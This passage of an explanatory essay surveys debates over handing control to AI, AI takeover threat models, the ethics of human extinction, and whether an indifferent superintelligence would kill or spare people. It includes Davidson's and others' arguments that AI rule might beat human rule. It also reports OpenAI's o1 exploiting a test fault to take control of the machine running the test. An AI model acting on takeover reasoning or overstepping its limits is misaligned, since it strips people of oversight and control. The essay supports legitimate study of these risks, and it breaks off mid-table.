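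Opponents of handoff often compare it with democracy, but the alternative might be rule by a single human, which Davidson fears more than rule by an AI. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, which he presents as a rough research note, he argues this partly because he expects AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, since people often benefit from behaving badly. But a human who seized the world would probably be crueler than most people, and an AI that seized it would probably be one that people had failed to align, possibly with alien values.

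An AI would probably be the more competent ruler, though a human with AI advisers might do about as well. Davidson's main reservation is that future models will spend more of their training learning to do profitable work on their own, which could make them less nice than today's.

Seizing power would reveal something bad about an AI, so in that respect Davidson's comparison favours handing power to an AI lawfully more than it favours an AI takeover. But a misaligned AI would also try to pass the tests and receive power lawfully, so people would have to trust their tests.

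In the online debate that produced the erotica example, which concerned the document setting out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, one commenter ranked five futures from best to worst:

1. Humans share power fairly equally.
2. AIs with good morals of their own control a decent part of the future.
3. AIs obey governments, companies and rich individuals, who own the future and treat most people badly.
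4. AI accidentally kills everyone.
5. There is suffering on an astronomical scale.

The commenter puts moral AIs above obedient ones because the powerful have so far needed everyone else as workers and soldiers, and once machines can do both jobs, ordinary people will depend on charity. Optimists say that even 1% of the vast wealth that results would make everybody rich. The commenter replies that powerful people also have an urge to dominate others, and that they would act on it too. Another comment describes the third future as an s-risk by default. If that is right, that future should rank below extinction.

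The case for obedient AIs is that teaching an AI not to resist correction may be simpler than teaching it the whole of morality, and that people can fix their mistakes if the AI accepts correction. The commenter doubts that obedience is much simpler, because a superintelligence that talks to people will influence them, and it needs to know a good deal about right and wrong to tell honest persuasion from manipulation.

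Even this defender of moral AIs ranks shared human power first, though only "some miracle" would bring it about. Someone can therefore prefer rule by AI to rule by the AI's owners and still consider both a loss.

### What the public wants

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the answers of the first 14,866 people to take an online survey that accompanied *Life 3.0*. Respondents said whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of the book's twelve scenarios they preferred. Separating these questions makes sense because someone might oppose building a superintelligence but, if one existed, trust it more than its owners.

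The answers are a poor guide to public opinion because the respondents selected themselves. People who answer a survey about a book on AI are likely to be unusually interested in AI, and perhaps unusually hopeful or worried about it. The large sample does not correct this bias, since additional volunteers of the same kind would share it.

Newer polls are better on this point, but they are about regulation. The Future of Life Institute, which hosts Tegmark's survey, reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of US adults want strong regulation of AI development, more like the oversight of medicines than industry self-regulation. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a *Newsweek* report (Castro, 2026), mentions more recent polling that also found broad support for oversight. People may want regulation because they fear for their jobs, distrust the companies or expect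 AI to go wrong, so these polls don't show whether they would accept a ruler they knew to be benevolent.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, writes that handing control to AI is extremely unpopular with the general public. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports it, with a higher share inside the AI companies. This is one observer's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, the people building AI are much more willing to give up control than the public is.

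### The argument between AI companies in November 2026

This difference became a public quarrel on 25 November 2026, when the news site Axios published Madison Mills's report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Mills (2026) reports that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once an AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse it authority. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei, the company's chief executive, has often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

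Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said in February of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps guided by human values. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

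Executives at other companies took the opposite view, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro reports that he also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk repeated his view that humans will become "like pet Labradors", though he has backed technology to connect brains to computers so that people can keep up.

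Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared AI rule to autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it were more efficient at making decisions. He also distinguished between an AI that governs society, which he opposes, and an AI that does a whole task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his charge that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.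 Axios stood by its story.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction covers some of them. Letting software drive because it crashes less often is very different from letting it write the laws. The economy in his essay is harder to classify as a task, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to a counterexample was a company slide from 2023.

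Amodei and Altman have said much the same thing about who should govern. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that handing control to a superintelligence is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer. He considers every alternative worse except not building superintelligence.

### Do the two sides disagree about value?

If people could dismiss a ruling AI at any time by majority vote, and it would always obey, most of the worry about mistakes would disappear. So would much of the worry about self-government, because the AI would resemble a very able official. Bentham's Bulldog accepts part of this, saying that if power is handed to AI early, people should ideally have a legal process for taking it back, such as a constitutional convention.

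Keeping the handoff reversible is hard to reconcile with the reasons for handing over. If people would ignore an AI's advice about wild animals, they might also remove an AI from power for acting on it. A handoff that they can really reverse would therefore not stop them from making the moral errors they are most attached to. Preventing those errors would require making the handoff irreversible on those issues.

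Suppose that nobody could ever remove the AI, but everyone knew for certain that it would always choose well. Alexander would apparently accept this arrangement, and so should anyone who thinks democracy is only a means to good decisions. Amodei's stated principle rules the arrangement out, because the AI would be efficient but not legitimate. In this case the two sides do disagree about value. But nobody will have such certainty about a real AI, and without it both sides have reason to want to be able to remove the AI.

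Much of the practical dispute is about whether people would keep the power to end the AI's rule. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argued that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly as instructed. Once AI can do all their work more cheaply, citizens become a cost to the state. They can still campaign for a larger share of what the machines produce, but governments that restrict civil liberties may then have an advantage over those that don't. People might still have a constitutional right to dismiss the AI but no power to enforce it. They might also not know when to use it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a world that still has clouds, trees and cats but where nobody understands finance, politics or science any more.

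Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, is more hopeful. His essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) adapts a lecture he gave at Harvard and presents his own views, not necessarily his employer's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his claim that people in the industry accept AI control because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He points out that anyone who had expected AI to displace people quickly would have predicted much higher unemployment by now. This is some evidence that people keep their place for longer than the theory predicts, though today's AIs are not superintelligent. Ball admits that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

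In response to the worry about irreversibility, Bentham's Bulldog argues that human rule can also become permanent, since people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. Obedient AI could make this worse by giving a ruler soldiers who never desert. But Carlsmith favors waiting because humans who stay in control can still hand over power later, and that reason holds unless a single person or group has taken control for good. Someone who prefers an early handoff has to think that human power is about to become permanent in the wrong hands, or that people would use the extra time to do something terrible.

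## What makes human extinction bad, or not bad

The AI developer in Teslo's account had resigned himself to permanent rule by a machine because he was even more afraid that everyone would die. Hardly anyone denies that it would be terrible for a superintelligence to kill us all, but people give different reasons. Some object only to the killing, and wouldn't mind if people had left Earth peacefully. Others think the killing is only a small part of the loss. These reasons determine which kinds of survival rank above extinction.

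### Dying out and being gone

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes *going extinct* from *being extinct*. Going extinct is a process that people live through, whether it takes a week or a century, and being extinct is the condition of the world afterwards. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. Someone can dread a painful death without minding that they will one day not exist.

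Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. On *equivalence views*, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. This fits a person-affecting view, since once everyone is gone, nobody is left to be harmed by the absence of people. If a superintelligence killed eight billion people violently, it would be the worst possible massacre, but it would be bad for the same reasons as any other. It might also be more frightening to live through, since people couldn't take comfort in the world going on. But if the superintelligence persuaded everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, and the last generation lived well and died of old age, extinction would not be bad on an equivalence view.

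Equivalence theorists disagree about whether a sudden and painless killing would be bad. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death cannot harm the person who dies, because that person no longer exists. Equivalence theorists who agree with him have little reason to object to a machine that kills everyone instantly and without warning. The rest hold that death harms people by taking away the years they would have had, so killing everyone painlessly would still be terrible.

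*Further-loss views* also count the loss of everything that will never happen because people are gone. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) gives a reason to look beyond the deaths. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time, and the key difference seems to be that others will outlive them. On the total view, the loss of those future lives outweighs everything else. If eight billion people each lost forty years of life, the total loss would be about 3 × 10^11 years, while Bostrom's lower bound for a humanity that settles space is 10^34 years of life. Whether extinction is violent, painless or voluntary therefore makes almost no difference. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy but thought that a universal refusal to have children would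 be the greatest crime conceivable.

On *pro-extinctionist views*, human extinction would be better than survival. Some supporters think life contains more bad than good, and others object to the harm humans do to animals and the natural world. Most want people to die out by choosing not to have children, though a few radicals favour killing everyone. The majority condemn violent extinction as strongly as anyone. They would generally condemn a painless killing too, because nobody had agreed to it, but they would still think the world better afterwards.

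The environmental argument for human extinction applies poorly to extinction caused by AI. Mogensen points out that an engineered pandemic would probably spare animals distantly related to humans. A machine that took the Earth apart for materials would kill those animals too, so anyone who wants humans gone to protect the environment has no reason to welcome that outcome.

### Parfit's comparison

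In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He ranks them in that order, from best to worst, and asks whether the difference is greater between the first two or the last two. The first difference is 99 times as large in number of deaths, and Parfit expected most people to think it was the greater one. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

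His reason is that survivors could rebuild. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole possible history lasted one day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would do so because of the lost happiness. Others care little about the sum of happiness but believe in what Sidgwick called "ideal goods", meaning science, the arts and progress towards a just world, whose highest achievements probably lie ahead. For this second group, extinction by AI may differ from extinction by nuclear war, because the machine might go on to do better science than humans ever could. Whether that matters depends on whether they value the discoveries themselves or the fact that people make them. Coghlan suggests in *What's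 The Worst That Could Happen?* that human life may be most marvellous because we can care morally for one another more than for anything else, and even a brilliant machine might not make up for the loss of that.

Both groups also assume that the future would be worth having. In a later book, Parfit wrote only that our descendants might make it very good, and Mogensen remarks that "might" is much weaker than "will".

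### How the public judges it

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) were the first to test Parfit's prediction about what most people would think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, they put a version of his comparison to 1,251 people in Britain. They changed "a nuclear war" to "a catastrophe" and had it kill 80% of people instead of 99%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

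Some participants saw this plain version, and the researchers randomly assigned the others to one of four altered versions. In one, zebras replaced people. In another, people were made sterile instead of being killed. In the third, participants were reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and in the fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and tested two of the versions on 196 Oxford students and on 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share who thought the gap between 80% and 100% was greater.

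| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. The zebra and sterilisation results suggest that this is partly because they think first of the victims, though the effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant in the US sample. Schubert and colleagues suspect that more people would agree with Parfit if they reflected carefully, and those who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to share his view. But the reminder was about the future, not the dead, so the higher figures it produced may not be closer to anyone's considered opinion. None of the five versions described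 a bad future, so the experiment cannot show how people would compare extinction with survival under a cruel machine.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China the simpler question of whether extinction within about a century would be good, bad or neither. Between 66% and 70% said bad, 7 to 9% said good, and the rest said neither. In 2019, 78% of an American sample had called extinction bad, but that question offered only two answers. Neither question tests Parfit's comparison, and no independent team seems to have repeated the test of it.

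Coleman and colleagues also asked Americans for their reasons. The most popular were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those dying. Participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad. Many people therefore seem to hold some kind of further-loss view, but give the future less weight than the victims when they have to compare the two.

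### Who counts as humanity

People who agree that human extinction would be bad may mean different things by "human extinction". Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, notes that philosophers have no clear agreement on what the word "humanity" means. Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they are not biological.

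Suppose a superintelligence kills all eight billion people and fills the galaxy with conscious machines. Humanity is then extinct in the ordinary sense, but it may not be on Greaves and MacAskill's definition, if the machines count as our descendants and matter as much as we do. Taken literally, Bostrom's definition would even include a paperclip maximiser, because it is intelligent and comes from Earth. He would still call its takeover an existential catastrophe, because he uses that term for any permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as for extinction.

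Torres warns that people who mean different things by "human extinction" can reach conflicting conclusions about which future is best. One person might sign a statement against human extinction while building the AI successors that another signatory most wants to prevent. Mogensen thinks the right definition depends on why someone wants humanity to survive. Those who want to conserve something precious that already exists will count only beings much like us. Those who care about which values guide the future could accept very alien descendants, provided that the values changed for good reasons. An AI that seized power would probably not meet that condition, even if it were happy.

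### A benevolent machine that wants no more people

In each of these cases the AI kills people because it doesn't care about them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes one that might end humanity out of kindness. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, builds the case in steps:

1. A superintelligence knows far more than we do and reasons better about everything, including ethics. People accept that it does.
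2. It is benevolent, and fully respects our interests and the values we gave it.
3. It discovers that conscious creatures on Earth suffer much more than they realise, because evolution has built self-deception into their nervous systems. Their lives almost never reach even a neutral balance.
4. It finds that suffering is more than the reverse of happiness, since it comes with an urgent need for change and a loss of control. Most people already sense this when they feel that helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a happy person happier.
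5. It infers that although we value happiness highly, we are implicitly committed to an even higher value, the reduction of suffering.
6. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing.

The machine concludes that it would be best for all future self-conscious beings on this planet never to exist. People cannot see this because of what Metzinger calls *existence bias*, a drive to go on living that evolution has made almost impossible to question. The machine then "decides to act benevolently". Metzinger doesn't say what it does, but he notes that anti-natalists, who think it is wrong or bad to bring new people into existence, generally oppose killing. He imagines the machine gently trying to persuade us, and predicts that we would go to war against it.

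He presents this as a thought experiment, not a forecast, and accepts that the third step may be false. A benevolent AI might also make it false by redesigning our brains so that our lives went well, though wild animals would still suffer. Another problem is that if people insist they are glad to be alive, the machine can treat this as a symptom of existence bias, so it is hard to see what they could say that would count as evidence against the bias.

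Lukas Gloor, who wrote about s-risks with Sotala, is sympathetic to much of this. He sees many reasons to think that reducing suffering is more important than creating happiness, and he finds some merit in the idea of existence bias. But in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, he objects that Metzinger considers only how lives feel and leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning.

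His main objection is that a machine can't work out ethics until its makers decide what that means. If they tell it to infer our values from our choices, it will never conclude that our wish to go on living is a bias, because that wish is part of its data. If they tell it to work out what better-informed, more consistent versions of us would want, they have to choose among many ways of resolving our contradictions. The machine can reach Metzinger's conclusion only if its makers chose a method that allowed it to. This undermines the idea that a cleverer mind would have discovered the conclusion for us, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

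Gloor then asks whether we would want to rule the conclusion out in advance. If the machine could convince us by argument alone, without tricks, we might accept that it knew our values better than we did. If it couldn't, we would have to decide whether to trust our own judgement or the way we had set the machine up. He would rather aim for a future that people with many different values could support, with comparatively little suffering and with safeguards against disaster. Universal anti-natalism probably wouldn't win that support, but redesigned brains might.

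### Can anyone lose by never existing?

Metzinger's sixth step is true but doesn't establish enough. People who never exist can't suffer, but they can't be happy either, and a further-loss theorist will count the missing happiness against the empty world. To block this reply, an anti-natalist needs a reason to count only the missing pain. The philosopher David Benatar supplies one with four claims:

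1. It is bad when there is pain.
2. It is good when there is pleasure.
3. It is good when there is no pain, whether or not anybody exists to benefit.
4. It is bad when there is no pleasure only if somebody exists who is missing out.

Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, however little pain the person's life contains. In his view, a person who exists has some pleasure, which is good, and some pain, which is bad. If the same person had never existed, the absence of pain would be good, but the absence of pleasure would not be bad. Mogensen quotes Benatar's view that it would be better "if there were no more people (and indeed no more conscious life)".

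*Benatar's asymmetry argument* uses a deserted island to explain his evidence. We are glad that no one is suffering there, but we aren't sad that no one is happy there. The main objection is that Benatar judges the two absences by different rules. If the absence of pain can be good when nobody benefits, it seems that the absence of pleasure should be bad when nobody misses it. If an absence matters only when it matters to someone, the missing pain shouldn't count either. If either rule is applied consistently, the argument no longer supports the conclusion that existence is always a harm.

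Benatar can answer that consistency would leave our reactions to the island unexplained. But a weaker asymmetry may explain them too. Roberts (2025) argues in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. On this view, an island of miserable people is worse than an empty one because the people who suffer exist, while an empty island is no worse than a happy one because nobody on it has lost anything. The view gives no reason to think that people with good lives should never have been born.

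Roberts answers the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks human extinction would be the worst outcome practically possible. McMahan uses Jonathan Glover's imaginary pill, which makes everyone alive as well off as possible but also infertile. In Roberts's version, people now alive have a wellbeing of 10 each if they all take the pill. If many refuse, the living have only 8, but a vast number of future people will have 10. McMahan thinks the outcome is worse if everyone takes the pill, and that this must be for the sake of the people who would have had good lives. He adds that if we should avoid creating a miserable child for that child's own sake, we should regret not creating a happy one for the same reason. Roberts accepts that possible people matter, but replies that the miserable child exists in the world where it suffers its loss, while the happy child never exists in the world where it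 loses out. This distinction shows a gap in McMahan's argument, though he could say that it assumes what he denies.

Parfit describes a way to reach a pro-extinctionist conclusion without thinking that most lives are bad. Suppose that in any one period extra happy people add value only up to some limit, while extra people with wretched lives always make things worse. Imagine a population in which nearly everyone is far better off than we are, but one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. As the population grows, the extra happy lives eventually stop adding value, but the wretched ones keep making things worse. If the population is large enough, it would be better if nobody existed.

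The Center on Long-Term Risk's example of an s-risk had the same ratio. Parfit could not believe the conclusion, because the same lives spread over many centuries, ten billion to a century, would count as very good. He did not respond by limiting the badness of suffering, since then, beyond some point, another person's agony would not be bad at all. His example instead counts against the idea that happy lives stop adding value, but he admitted he had not found a theory that solved all these problems.

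### Extinction or a bad regime

Suppose a superintelligence takes over and lets people live. Under a *poor* regime, they have little freedom and few prospects, but their lives are still worth living. Under a *cruel* one, most lives are worse than not existing.

An equivalence theorist would choose a poor regime over a massacre, since the massacre would take away lives that people want to keep. A cruel regime could be worse than a massacre, because it would harm everyone born into it, while people who are never born suffer nothing. A peaceful extinction through childlessness would clearly be better than a cruel regime. It might be neither better nor worse than a poor regime, since on Roberts's view the extra generations would not make the world better just by having lives worth living.

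Further-loss theorists disagree about how survival under a poor regime compares with extinction. On the total view, ten billion people living under such a regime for a billion years would have 10^19 years of life. That is far better than extinction if nothing of value replaces them, but a tiny fraction of the 10^34 years humanity might have had. If the regime were cruel, extinction would be much better. Coghlan describes a utilitarian ranking in which the worst calamity is suffering without much enjoyment to make up for it, followed by the end of sentient life. Someone who values human achievement might think a poor regime little better than extinction if the machine did all the science and art.

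McMahan's view that extinction is the worst outcome is harder to apply, because it implies that even a cruel regime is better than extinction. Roberts finds this troubling, and thinks anyone who starts from McMahan's intuition will struggle to avoid it. McMahan could perhaps reply that such a cruel regime isn't practically possible, but that is much less certain with a superintelligence in charge.

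For a pro-extinctionist like Benatar, extinction is better than life under either regime, and even under a benevolent one. But a life that was not worth starting may still be worth continuing, so he can want people under a poor regime to live out their lives and have no children. If the regime forced them to have children, the only alternative might be a massacre. The massacre would then seem to cause less total harm, since it would prevent an unlimited number of future births. Most pro-extinctionists would still refuse, because they think it is wrong to kill people even to bring about the extinction they prefer.

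## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone

People could live under a poor regime instead of going extinct only if an indifferent superintelligence left some of them alive. The common ranking assumes that it would kill everyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs have no concern for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt also want to prevent an AI takeover, but they think there is a good chance that most people would survive one.

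### How it could happen without malice

People need air, water, food and a tolerable temperature, and a machine with almost any large goal has other uses for the matter and energy that provide them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares this to how humans treat orangutans. Most humans wish orangutans well, but humans still destroy their forests for the land.

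Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a machine could use the Earth's matter and energy even though the universe has plenty elsewhere. It can draw energy from both the Sun and the Earth's living things, provided that the living things yield more energy than it takes to collect them. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of plants and animals gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. That is a small gain, but a slightly earlier start would let the machine's probes reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. Even if the machine left living things alone, they would freeze once it built a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures all of a star's light, around the Sun. It might also take the Sun apart to build computers, since *On Eating the Sun* points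 out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years.

Waste heat might kill people sooner. MIRI expects that self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months, even if the AI was too powerful to see humans as a threat. Human industry uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the Sun. If industry doubled thirteen times, it would give off more heat than the Earth absorbs in sunlight, and the planet would eventually warm by more than 50°C. At one doubling a week, the doublings would take three months. Nobody knows whether machines could multiply that fast, but slower growth would only postpone the problem, unless the AI moved its industry into space. Christiano, who disputes much of Soares's argument, finds this route to mass death much more plausible than a Dyson sphere.

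An AI with no use for the Earth might still want to get rid of people, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than monitoring them while they tried to evade the monitors. One commenter answers that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If that is right, fear of a rival is a strong motive for killing people only while the AI is still fairly weak.

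### Why people could not pay their way

People might survive by being useful to a superintelligence. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* illustrates this with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes them all itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

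The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians survive and keep their land. Freedonia might do better still by seizing Sylvania and running it with Freedonian methods. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but the work was often worth less than their hay, and many of them were made into glue. Similarly, a superintelligence would keep people as workers only if they could produce more of what it wanted from their share of food and sunlight than its own machines could from the same resources.

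The same reasoning applies to other uses for people, several of which Mowshowitz lists in his *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. For example, a superintelligence could design pets that it liked better than people, even if people made tolerable ones. Being interesting would not help people much either. An AI that enjoyed studying minds could use the same matter to build more fascinating ones, according to *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the book's online supplement. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* describes two claims as central: humans are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

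The first claim is convincing for a mature superintelligence with full control of its surroundings. Horses still exist, though, and Soares agrees that this is because some people like having them around. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the second claim.

### The price of a little sunlight

Some supporters of fast AI development argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky's essay answers them by working out what that would cost. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with the same radius as the planet, *R*, which is about 6.4 × 10^6 metres. By the time the Sun's light has travelled the distance to the Earth, *d*, or about 1.5 × 10^11 metres, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth's share of the light is therefore

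π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would lose that fraction of its energy income. The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. Even if he gave away money at random in amounts of $77, he would run out before he had made three billion gifts, and there are far more than three billion things he could spend it on.

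This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system alone. A machine that places no value on people will not give up even a tiny share of its resources to keep them alive. But the less it has to give up, the less it needs to care about people to do so, and it might have to give up less than the sunlight figure suggests. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth, though growing food would take much more. Yudkowsky himself uses the 800-gigawatt figure to argue that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so even in a small solar system.

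If the AI goes on to settle other galaxies, one star's light hardly matters, and sparing people would mainly delay its expansion. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He thinks the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It could lose even less, perhaps a trillionth, if it kept people only as uploads. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain a similar share by killing everyone, between a billionth and a trillionth.

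One might also ask why the AI would want the whole Sun when a few gigawatts might be enough. Yudkowsky replies that companies train AIs to solve hard problems, and that this training makes the AIs persistent. His example is OpenAI's model o1, which the company asked to break into a server in a 2024 test. A fault in the test had kept the server from starting, so o1 searched the network, found a second fault that gave it control of the machine running the test, and started a new copy of the server with a command to print the text o1 was supposed to steal. This is good evidence that a model will work around obstacles to a task, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would want a whole star.

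Yudkowsky's simpler argument is that developers would select against unambitious AIs. If an AI escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would count it as a failure and build another. An unambitious AI might even build an ambitious one to save itself effort. A single expansionist AI could be enough to block out the Sun, unless other AIs stopped it.

### Would it care a little?

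Christiano points out that people willingly spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, or about $100 a year, on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI's preferences would probably be messy, like people's, and it would have dealt with humans from the beginning. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care about humans at all. He could accept a 50% chance that it would care slightly, but not a chance as low as 10%.

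An AI could have some concern for humans without feeling affection for them. Another commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. It would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of existing humans, or those of a species of intelligent octopus.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, that there are many ways to care slightly about people and that very few of them would go well. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Its other preferences might also distort its concern for people.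 Humans who want to preserve nature would probably remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might make similar changes to us. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares adds that a very different mind would fill in the details of kindness differently.

Christiano answers that people who were trying to help a weaker species, and found that it hated their help, would try something else. Respect for what others want is a common part of kindness, and it doesn't require a complete theory of what is good for them. This seems a fair reply to the nematode paradise and the fatal wish, since an AI would have to be oddly careless to allow either. It is a weaker reply to slow editing, in which people agree to each change and end up as something they would never have chosen to be. Both sides are also reasoning from a single intelligent species, humans,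 who have been kind to some animals and have wiped out others.

### Somebody else might pay

An AI that didn't care about people might still preserve them if it thought someone else would value them. For example, if it expected to meet aliens, it might store human brain scans in the hope of selling them. Soares finds this plausible, but he says that ending up in an alien zoo is not usually what people hope for when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave us alone.

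A stranger proposal is *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants, because each can predict how the other will behave. On some interpretations of quantum physics, there are other branches of reality in which humans built an AI that shares their values. Those humans might give up a little of their universe to make something that our AI wants, provided that AIs like ours spare the people they defeat. They could also simulate AIs that have just taken over, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. Christiano thinks humans would gladly trade away much more than a billionth of a universe to survive.

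This requires an AI that finds such reasoning persuasive and a buyer who wants these particular people. A reader of Greenblatt's notes doubts that there would be many such buyers, because kind aliens would have to mind the loss of humanity so much that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for it. The reader puts the chance that dealings with aliens would save people at 5 to 10%, and the chance that trades with other branches would at about 1%. Greenblatt agrees that most beings would have better uses for their resources, but thinks that a tiny fraction willing to trade might be enough, since saving people would take so few resources. Nobody has a good way to estimate that fraction. Even if the trade happened, the AI would deliver whatever the buyer had asked for, which might not be what people wanted.

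### Does slight concern count as indifference?

A superintelligence that cares even slightly about people is not indifferent. If it values their good for its own sake, it is benevolent to a very small degree. If it only likes having a few humans around, as a collector might, it has a preference about people that need not be good for them. An AI that keeps people alive only because aliens will pay for them is still indifferent.

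Greenblatt accepts that if AIs held effectively all the power and had no motive of any kind to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. Soares says his post was only about an AI that is utterly indifferent. But Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because others would reward them for it. He therefore expects that most AIs that took over would have some reason to spare us, while Soares and Yudkowsky expect that most would have none.

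### How many people would die

In notes he calls low-effort and very speculative, Greenblatt supposes that misaligned AIs have taken over and divides the possible deaths by cause.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
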